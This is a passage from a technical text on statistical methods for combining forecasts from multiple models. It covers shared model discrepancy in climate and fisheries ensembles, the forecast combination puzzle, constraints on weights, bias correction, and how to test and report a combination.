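Without prior information about y, both versions give the same normal distribution, centred on the average forecast with variance t² + s²/K. With prior information, their forecasts differ. For example, five models with t² = 2 and s² = 1 might average 4 degrees above normal, and the prior might have mean zero and variance 4. In Chandler's version this prior describes the real climate, and the combined forecast is 2.6 degrees above normal. In the other version it describes the consensus, which the five models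 determine quite well, and the forecast is 3.8 degrees above normal. The forecaster has to decide which quantity the prior knowledge is about. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*, find it more natural to treat the actual climate as the part we understand, which the models represent, plus the part we don't.

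Rougier and colleagues assume coexchangeability, which means that the models are exchangeable (nobody has grounds to tell them apart in advance) and that reality has the same relationship to each of them. Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction*, write the statistical model as three equations. Each simulation is a common mean plus its own residual, reality is that mean (possibly rescaled) plus a discrepancy, and the observations are reality plus measurement error. The calculation needs only means and variances. The ensemble average contains everything relevant in the simulations, so the models get equal weights.

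Chandler's framework allows unequal weights. A simulator's weight depends on its internal variability, on how closely it is expected to agree with the others, on the variability of the real climate, and on how far the simulators collectively tend to depart from reality.

In Rougier and colleagues' version, the variance of the forecast never falls below the variance of the discrepancy, however many models the forecaster adds. The same is true of Chandler's version if the forecaster has no other information about the outcome. More simulations can locate the consensus exactly, but they provide no information about how far it is from reality.

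In the earlier example, where every simulation was 1 °C too warm, applying Tebaldi and colleagues' method to ninety models gave an estimate 0.90 °C too warm. Adding a discrepancy whose variance equals that of one model around the consensus reduces the error to 0.09 °C. The estimate stays close to the observation because the ninety models together get roughly the weight of one.

Astfalck and colleagues used the approach to reconstruct the sea-surface temperature and sea ice of the last ice age, about 19,000 to 23,000 years ago. They combined one simulation per modelling group with evidence from sea-bed sediments. Their reconstruction showed that the conditions commonly used to drive ice-sheet simulations of that period were implausible.

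### How much of a past discrepancy carries over

A forecaster who models the discrepancy can also use the consensus's past error to correct a projection. Chandler suggested estimating the historical discrepancy variance from the single observed difference between the consensus and reality, and treating the future discrepancy as the past one plus an additional change. Suppose the consensus is 2 °C too warm today, so the estimated variance is 4 °C², and the forecaster sets the variance of the additional change at half that. A projection of 17 °C then becomes 15 °C, with a discrepancy standard deviation of 1.4 °C.

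Sansom and colleagues criticise this estimate because it relies on a single number. If the true discrepancy variance is 2, the consensus has a 28% chance of lying within half a degree of reality. The estimated variance would then be less than 0.25, an eighth of the true value, and the forecast would be far too confident.

Sansom and colleagues follow Rougier and colleagues in setting the variance of the discrepancy to κ² times the variance of the models around the consensus. Setting κ = 1 treats reality as one more model. Rougier and colleagues suggested κ = 1.2 for surface temperature, and Sansom and colleagues adopted that value. The forecaster has to fix κ in advance. In the running example, the correct value would be 1.41. With κ = 1.2, the 90% intervals from five models contain 84% of outcomes, compared with 78% for κ = 1.

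Sansom and colleagues then estimate how much of a past discrepancy persists. If models that are too cold today also warm more than the others, the relationship can correct the projection. They write

expected future discrepancy = β × past discrepancy

and estimate β from differences among the models. With β = 1 the bias stays constant, and the projected warming does not change. With β = 0 it disappears by the future period, so a model that starts too cold has to warm more to get there.

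They applied this to Arctic winter temperatures in 2069–2099 under a moderate-emissions scenario. To make exchangeability plausible, they used 13 models, one per centre and with as few shared components as possible. Near Devon Island in northern Canada, the real climate was an estimated 3.7 °C warmer than the consensus. There β was 0.4, so the projected warming fell from the consensus value of 6.6 °C to 4.4 °C, and its standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 3.2 °C. The physical explanation is that models with too much sea ice are too cold today and warm strongly when the ice melts and the dark sea absorbs more sunlight.

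The correction is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 5.3 °C less warming to 0.6 °C more. Near Svalbard, the same method estimated β at 1.4, which added about 1 °C to a projected warming of 10.5 °C and did little to narrow the uncertainty.

The choice of models also influenced the result. An earlier analysis of 22 models had found a much weaker relationship in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska. Sansom and colleagues traced the difference to four models, two much too warm and two much too cold, that all projected similar warming. Leaving these models out strengthened the relationship. Sansom and colleagues also checked exchangeability by predicting each model from the others, and found no significant departures from it. But this test provides no information about κ, because it compares models only with other models.

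### Fish in the North Sea

Spence, Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction*, asked what would have happened to bottom-dwelling fish in the North Sea if all fishing had stopped after 2013. They had trawl surveys from 1986 to 2013 and five ecosystem models, which represented different species in different groups. They could not use ordinary BMA because the developers had fitted the models to different data.

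They split the shared discrepancy into a permanent part δ and a temporary part η that fades:

y_t − m_t = δ + η_t,

η_t = R η_(t−1) + noise.

With a single species, R is a number between −1 and 1. Suppose δ = 1, the temporary part is now 2, and R is 0.7. The expected discrepancy is 3 today, 2.4 next year, 1.3 after five years and 1.1 after ten. A recent misfit strongly affects next year's forecast but has little effect on the one for 2050, while the permanent part remains in both.

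Each model also has its own discrepancy, made up of the same two parts. Correlations between species then allow a model that predicts only cod and sole to provide some information about monkfish.

| Group | Probability of more fish in 2050 than in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Sole | 93% |
| Common species, such as cod and haddock | 90% |
| Monkfish and similar species | 88% |
| Poor cod and rays | 55% |
| Other bottom-dwelling fish | 17% |

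The forecast was most uncertain for the last group, which none of the models represented separately. The probability of a larger total was 55%, assuming the survey nets catch all groups equally well.

These probabilities describe one person's beliefs. Julia Blanchard, one of the researchers, acted as decision maker and supplied the priors. In a simpler example, Michael Spence did the same. He judged, for instance, how likely one randomly chosen model was to show a faster recovery of large fish than another if it showed a faster recovery of seabirds and mammals. Software turned these judgments into prior distributions for the correlations between the recovery times.

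That example had no observations. Spence estimated an 84% probability that, after a 41% cut in fishing, five of the six indicators of a healthy sea would recover within ten years. This probability describes the models' consensus, which could differ from reality by an unknown amount. The North Sea forecast includes the shared discrepancy, but the forecast cannot be tested because fishing did not stop.

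### Who decides how large the discrepancy is

The main objection to modeling a shared discrepancy is that the data barely identify it, so the prior determines the answer. The table shows forecasts from the same five models with s² = 1, under different assumptions about the typical size of the shared error.

| Assumed standard deviation of the shared error | 90% interval around the average | Chance that the outcome is more than 3 degrees above the average |
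|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | ±1.8 degrees | 0.3% |
| 1.2 degrees | ±2.1 degrees | 1.0% |
| 2 degrees | ±3.4 degrees | 7% |
| 3 degrees | ±5.0 degrees | 16% |

The five forecasts can't show which row is right, so we have to use past outcomes, and the estimate improves slowly as they accumulate. With n independent errors of the combined forecast, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), which is 63% for five errors and 32% for twenty. Sansom and colleagues point out that estimating even the historical discrepancy would require an extremely long series, because it changes slowly. The future discrepancy can't be estimated at all, because there are no observations of it yet.

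A related difficulty, called confounding, arises when a model has adjustable parameters. Suppose a model predicts warming as θ times a measure of greenhouse gases, now equal to 1, and the observed warming is 1 °C. Both θ = 1 with no discrepancy and θ = 0.8 with a discrepancy of 0.2 °C fit the observation perfectly, so it favours neither. If the gas measure rises to 3 and the discrepancy stays constant, the first projects 3.0 °C of warming and the second 2.6 °C.

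Spence and colleagues concede part of the objection. Their forecast depends to some extent on the priors for the models' own short-term discrepancies, because no model represents the last group of fish explicitly. They recommend checking what the whole statistical model implies for a period before the observations begin and asking whether the decision maker finds it believable. They also cite Demetriou's doctoral thesis on climate models, in which the shared discrepancy was the largest source of uncertainty and allowing related models to have similar discrepancies hardly changed the results. If that holds more widely, a forecaster should spend more effort on the prior for the shared error than on how the models are related.

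One reply is that leaving the term out is also a prior, and an extreme one, because it sets the shared error to exactly zero. That would give an interval of ±0.7 degrees in the table. Chandler argues that some subjective judgements are inevitable in interpreting several climate projections, and that his framework makes them explicit. These are good reasons to include the term, but they don't help anyone choose between 1 degree and 3 degrees.

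Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, show how to measure part of the shared error. They divide a model's discrepancy into an internal part, which experiments on the model can reveal, and an external part, which they can't. To assess the internal part, the modeller varies the model's simplifications, for example by changing a parameter that is normally fixed, letting a constant drift over time, altering the starting conditions, adding small random disturbances at every step, or using a finer grid. The scatter of the results shows how much the simplifications matter.

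Their example is a simple predator-prey model, which they ran with 750 combinations of parameters. They kept the 60 runs that matched the observations of the first population peak, allowing a cautious discrepancy of 15%. For each of the 60, they then tried 200 combinations of different starting populations and birth and death rates that changed slowly over time. The resulting discrepancy was well below 15%. At the one setting they examined most closely, the starting populations caused most of the discrepancy at early times, and the changing rates sometimes caused most of it later.

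The experiments also show how the errors at different times are related, which a forecaster needs to know. Suppose the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 80 animals at the first peak and 120 at the second, with a correlation of 0.7, and the count's measurement error has a standard deviation of 50. If the model exceeds the count at the first peak by 100 animals, the forecast of the second should come down by about 76, and its standard deviation falls from 120 to 97. Goldstein and colleagues made this kind of correction in their example, which moved the forecasts towards the true second peak and made them less uncertain.

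They address the confounding problem by assessing each source of uncertainty separately before comparing the model with data, instead of estimating the discrepancy from the misfit between the two. They therefore do not have to decide whether a parameter value or a discrepancy explains a given observation. However, the result depends on the modeller's judgements about how much to vary each simplification.

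The test was also favourable, because the artificial reality differed from the model mainly in its starting populations and slowly changing rates, the same features they varied. For everything else they added a nominal external discrepancy of 2%. In an ensemble, such experiments could reveal an error that the models share because they all use the same coarse grid or the same fixed constant, but not one caused by a process that no modeller has thought of. The forecaster still has to judge how much to allow for such processes. Sansom and colleagues suggest using the spread within a family of closely related models as a rough lower limit.

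### When the past bias does not persist

All of these corrections assume that past errors help predict future ones. If the models were 2 degrees too warm in the training period and are 1 degree too cold now, subtracting the old bias makes the forecast 3 degrees too cold.

Liu and Vasnev simulated such changes with two forecasts whose errors were each correlated from one period to the next. Halfway through the 120 periods, one or both of these correlations changed. The table gives the mean squared error after the change, relative to that of an uncorrected average.

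| Change in the two correlations | Subtracting half of the last error | Fraction estimated from all past errors |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| From 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| From 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The fixed fraction did better than the estimated one in every case, because the estimate still relied on errors from before the change. By the earlier formula, subtracting half of the last error raises the mean squared error by 25% if successive errors are unrelated, and lowers it by 55% if their correlation is 0.8. Subtracting the whole error lowers it only slightly more, by 60%, at a correlation of 0.8, but doubles it if the errors are unrelated.

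The stated uncertainty should also allow for changes in the bias. In the example with ten past errors, the remaining variance of 0.095 is correct only if the bias stays constant. If the forecaster thinks the bias could drift by about 0.7 degrees before the forecast date, the drift adds a variance of about 0.5, for a total of about 0.6. For a projection decades ahead, drift could be the larger part of the uncertainty, and past errors contain little information about it.

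## Choosing a method and testing the result

Subtracting a bias that has since changed makes a forecast worse, and so does fitting weights to too few cases. Five questions about the data and the models help avoid both mistakes.

### Five questions, in order

The choice of method depends on how many verified past forecasts are available. Neighbouring errors are correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of forecasts. If daily errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, 90 forecasts contain about as much information as 30 independent ones. Ten independent cases are enough for a rough estimate of the ensemble's average error, a few dozen are enough for a usable estimate of its spread as well, and estimating the model weights usually takes hundreds.

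Could one of the models be true? Outside computer simulations the answer is nearly always no, and more data will not change that.

Are some models near-copies? Shared code and closely correlated past errors both suggest it. Copies distort equal weights and posterior-probability weights the most.

A plot of the whole ensemble's average error on each past occasion usually shows whether that error is stable. The error may stay on one side of zero, drift slowly, or change sign without any pattern, and each case needs a different correction.

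The forecaster has to judge whether future conditions will resemble the past, because past data can't settle the question. The less alike the two are, the less the forecaster should trust the fitted weights and corrections.

The forecaster can use the answers to choose parts of a method and combine them. For example, with 300 independent cases, two families of models and a drifting error, the forecaster could reasonably weight models equally within each family, use stacking to weight the families, and correct for the latest error.

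| Situation | Method | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no verified forecasts | Equal weights and a shared discrepancy of stated size | Needs almost no data | The prior decides how wide the forecast is |
| A few dozen | Equal weights, one bias correction, one fitted spread | Only two numbers to estimate | One very bad model can spoil the average |
| Hundreds, from outside forecasters | Mixture weights | Fits weights and spread together | Overfits if the training window is short |
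| Hundreds, from models fitted to the same data | Stacking | Scores each model on cases left out of its fit | Keeps any bias that all the models share |
| One model could be true | Posterior-probability weights | Best on average if the assumption holds | Backs one wrong model if it doesn't |
| Near-copies and little past data | Diluted priors or a similarity discount | Stops a large family from dominating | Can penalise models that agree because they are right |
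| Models contain the shared error in different amounts, long record | Factor-model or shrunken covariance weights | Can cancel part of the shared error | Small mistakes in the loadings can add error |
| Average error stable | Subtract the average past error, shrunk towards zero | Moves the centre of the forecast | Adds error if the bias reverses |
| Average error drifts | Subtract about half the latest error, or use Bayesian predictive synthesis | Follows the drift | Needs outcomes before the next forecast is due |
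| Average error changes sign unpredictably | Wider spread, recalibration or a wide component | Restores coverage | The centre stays wrong |
| Future unlike the past | Shared discrepancy with extra variance for drift | Makes the doubt explicit | No data can check its size |

### Why equal weights are the baseline

Equal weights need no estimation and are surprisingly hard to beat. In Spyros Makridakis's first large forecasting competition, which used 1,001 time series, the simple average outperformed the individual methods. Wang and colleagues report that simple combinations were still competitive in the recent M4 competition, where an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts. Studies have repeatedly found that weights fitted to past errors don't do better than equal weights, though in theory they should. This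 is called the forecast combination puzzle, after work by Stock and Watson in 2004.

The average does not always win, though. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, cite a re-examination of the earlier M3 competition in which the one combination beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

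The usual explanation of the puzzle is error in estimating the weights. In the earlier example, five models have own-error variances of 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 2 and a shared error of variance 2. Equal weights give the combination an error variance of 2.22, and perfect weights would reduce it to 2.18. Estimating all the covariances from n independent cases multiplies the 2.18 by about 1 + 4/(n − 5), so estimated weights match equal weights only at about 234 cases, or 58 years of quarterly forecasts.

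Without the shared error, better weights would reduce the variance from 0.22 to 0.18, and estimated weights would break even at about 24 cases. The reduction is 0.04 with or without the shared error, because it comes entirely from the models' own errors. But the error added by estimating the weights is proportional to the total error, most of which is shared. When the shared error is large, estimated weights therefore need many more cases to break even.

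According to Liu and Vasnev, estimated weights can also perform poorly because the errors of a combined forecast are often correlated over time, which makes ordinary regression inefficient for estimating the weights. In their data, correcting for the latest error made poorly performing estimated weights competitive.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) tries to avoid estimating weights from a short record. It trains a neural network on artificial series, each a random mixture of two standard types of time-series model, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The correct weight for each series is known, so the network can learn to produce weights and forecasts directly. But because every training series is a mixture of these two types, the network is not trained on series that neither type can describe.

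Equal weights fail when one model is far worse than the others. If one of five models has an own-error variance of 25 instead of 1, the average has an error variance of 3.16, and dropping that model reduces it to 2.25. Such a model is easy to identify from a short record. The median and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts, limit its effect without the need to estimate weights. Wang and colleagues describe a compromise by Diebold and Shin, which first drops some forecasts and then moves the remaining weights towards equality.

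### Restrictions on the weights

A forecaster who does fit weights has to decide which values to allow. The weights can be unrestricted, required to add up to one, or each required to lie between 0 and 1. Stacking and mixture weights impose both conditions. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, found that tighter restrictions generally increase the bias of the combined forecast and reduce its variance. They derive an upper limit on the expected squared error when each weight lies between 0 and 1, and this upper limit is smaller when the weights also add up to one. The error has no such limit when the weights are unrestricted or only have to add up to one.

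They also ran 16 simulations with 10,000 observations each, in which every candidate model used a few of the available predictors. The table gives mean squared errors for two of these simulations. In one, the predictors are normally distributed and no two models share a predictor. In the other, the models share predictors, which sometimes take extreme values.

| Weights | Separate predictors, fitting data | Separate predictors, new data | Shared, extreme predictors, fitting data | Shared, extreme predictors, new data |
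|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.01 | 1.02 | 8.0 | 483 |
| Add up to one | 1.04 | 1.06 | 9.0 | 397 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 34.4 | 22.6 |
| Both conditions | 6.10 | 6.18 | 48.0 | 28.7 |

In the harder simulation, the weights that best fitted the past data had by far the largest errors on new data. Keeping each weight between 0 and 1 without fixing their sum did best or tied for best on new data in 13 of the 16 simulations.

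That result is partly due to the design. Each model used only some of the predictors and so explained only part of the outcome, and weights adding up to more than one could combine the parts. Weather models each forecast the whole temperature, so weights that don't add up to one introduce an extra term, (w_1 + … + w_K − 1)y, into the error of the combined forecast, where y is the actual temperature. If the weights add up to 0.99 and the temperature is 290 kelvins, the forecast is 2.9 degrees too cold even if every model is exactly right.

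None of these restrictions removes a constant error that all the models share. Among the regressions Zou and colleagues analyse, only the one with an intercept gives an unbiased forecast in that case. For an ensemble with a shared error, it therefore makes sense to use non-negative weights that sum to one and to estimate a single constant separately.

### Limiting the loss from a bad correction

A correction can also make a forecast worse, so Kim and colleagues keep the uncorrected forecast in the combination. For forecasting models that the user cannot retrain, they combine three forecasts: the original, one with a correction learned once from old errors, and one with a correction that follows recent errors. As outcomes arrive, the method multiplies each forecast's weight by a factor that shrinks as that forecast's loss grows, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

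They tested this on 28 pairs of a data set and a forecasting model, and the results ranged from 0.15% worse than the original forecast to 11.5% better. They then applied it to the day-ahead electricity demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The combination reduced the mean squared error in all seven, by anywhere from almost nothing to 57%. Corrections used alone were riskier. Where the published forecast was already accurate, the correction that follows recent errors raised the mean squared error by 85%, and a separate one, fitted on held-out data, raised it by 102%. The correction learned once from old errors made the forecasts worse in three zones.

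Errors in the demand data also gave the corrected forecasts a shared bias that no weights could remove. Grid operators publish a provisional demand figure first and a settled one later. When Kim and colleagues trained the corrections on provisional figures and scored the forecasts against settled ones, only four of the seven zones improved. Training on settled figures restored the improvement in all seven zones, even with a thirty-day delay.

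### A test on later data

The most useful test of a combination is to fit it on one period and score it on the next.

1. On the earlier period, fit everything that depends on data, including the bias corrections, the weights, the spread and the length of any training window.
2. Leave a gap before the later period as long as the lead time plus the delay before outcomes appear.
3. Forecast every occasion in the later period. If the weights will change regularly in real use, refit them during the test too, each time using only the outcomes available on that date.
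4. Score the combination beside equal weights, a long-run climate forecast, and the model that was best in the earlier period.

If errors depend on the season, the later period should cover at least a full year. The test should use the version of the outcomes that users care about, as the electricity example shows.

A comparison of log scores needs an uncertainty range that allows for serial correlation. For example, a combination might score 0.05 higher per day than equal weights over 200 days, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the daily difference. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 0.4/√200 = 0.028 and the 90% range would run from 0.003 to 0.097, so the combination would appear better. But if the differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 days give only about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error is then 0.049 and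 the range runs from −0.03 to 0.13, which leaves it unclear which is better.

A forecaster can avoid estimating the correlation by dividing the test period into blocks much longer than the errors persist. In the example, ten blocks of 20 consecutive days would be long enough. The scatter of the ten block averages then gives the standard error.

Some improvements are too small to detect in a realistic test. In the five-model example, perfect weights improve the log score by only about 0.009 per occasion compared with equal weights, and that gain needs about 900 independent occasions to reach twice its standard error. Removing a constant shared bias of 1 degree improves the score by about 0.23 and needs only about 35 occasions to reach the same threshold. Most of the testing effort should therefore go into the bias correction.

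Coverage is easier to check. Of 200 independent outcomes, about 180 should fall inside the 90% intervals, give or take 4, so a count of 170 suggests that the intervals are too narrow. Serial correlation widens this margin too. To build the histogram, the forecaster records the probability that the combined forecast gave to values up to each outcome, then counts how many of these probabilities fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The histogram's shape means the same as it does in a rank histogram of the ensemble's members.

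The forecaster should then leave out one family of related models at a time, refit on the earlier period and repeat the checks on the later one. If nothing changes, the family was redundant. If coverage drops sharply, the remaining models probably share an error that the omitted family had offset, and the ensemble depends on that family more than its weight may suggest.

A forecaster who tries ten versions of a method on the later period and keeps the best one has used that period for fitting. That version's score will be too good, so the forecaster needs a final period that played no part in the choice. Zou and colleagues use a three-way split of this kind to choose among restrictions on the weights. They fit the models on one part of the data and the weights on another, then pick the restriction that gives the shortest prediction intervals on the third. Their split is random, but forecasts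 over time need three consecutive periods.

### Treating one model as the truth

Projections for 2080 cannot yet be checked against observations, so climate researchers often use one of the models as a stand-in for reality. They remove it from the ensemble, treat its simulation of the present as the observations, and use the other models to predict its future. They then compare the prediction with the future that the removed model simulated, and repeat the test for every model.

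Olson and colleagues did this for the warming at which Arctic summer sea ice disappears. They began with 33 models and dropped two that clearly disagreed with the observations, one of which had lost its September ice before the present day. They set the typical tolerance for calling a model adequate to f times the typical gap between a model and its nearest neighbour, and chose f = 3 because the 90% intervals then contained the stand-in truth about 90% of the time. A second round of tests using only the average ice extent also supported f = 3.

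This test can expose a method that is overconfident about the differences between models. It can also show whether present-day measurements help predict the future, at least within the ensemble. In the sea-ice study, the predictions did correlate with the stand-in values. But with only 31 trials, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a method whose true coverage is 80% could easily pass. Close relatives of the stand-in also make the test too easy, so Knutti and colleagues repeated theirs with one model per institution. Olson and colleagues removed only the stand-in itself.

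The more serious limitation is that the test cannot detect a shared error. If model j is the stand-in truth, the error of model k is

f_k − f_j = (b + e_k) − (b + e_j) = e_k − e_j.

When one of the models stands in for the real outcome, the shared error b cancels, because the stand-in has it too. Suppose there are five models with s² = 1, and the forecaster predicts each from the average of the other four. The error variance in the test is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, whatever the shared error is. The forecaster then widens the intervals until they cover the stand-in 90% of the time, and uses the same width for the real outcome.

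| Variance of the shared error | Error variance in the test | Actual error variance | Coverage in the test | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 90% | 78% |
| 9 | 1.25 | 9.25 | 90% | 45% |

The test gives the right width only when the shared error has the same variance as a single model's own error, so that reality behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Otherwise the forecaster has to add an allowance for the shared error afterwards, and the test doesn't help to choose its size.

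### What to report

A table of weights is easy to misread unless the kind of weight is labeled. Maia and colleagues describe the weights in their BMA formula as posterior probabilities of the models, but the weights they use follow a fixed schedule. They do publish the schedule, so a careful reader can see that the weights do not measure evidence for the models.

The report should also give the variable, lead time, period and approximate number of independent cases in the data used to set the weights. It should say which models the forecaster grouped or discounted because they are related, and how the forecast allows for shared error. It should show the equal-weight forecast beside the weighted one, with scores for both on later data.

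For the Packwood forecast of June 2000, such a statement could read as follows. The weights are mixture weights, fitted by maximum likelihood to 48-hour temperature forecasts for all stations in the region over the previous 25 days of available data. Each of the five members has its own weight, but three started from analyses by the same centre, so a low weight may only mean that a member resembles another. A straight-line correction for each member removes constant bias. The width of the curves allows for shared errors of the size that occurred in those 25 days, but not for larger ones.
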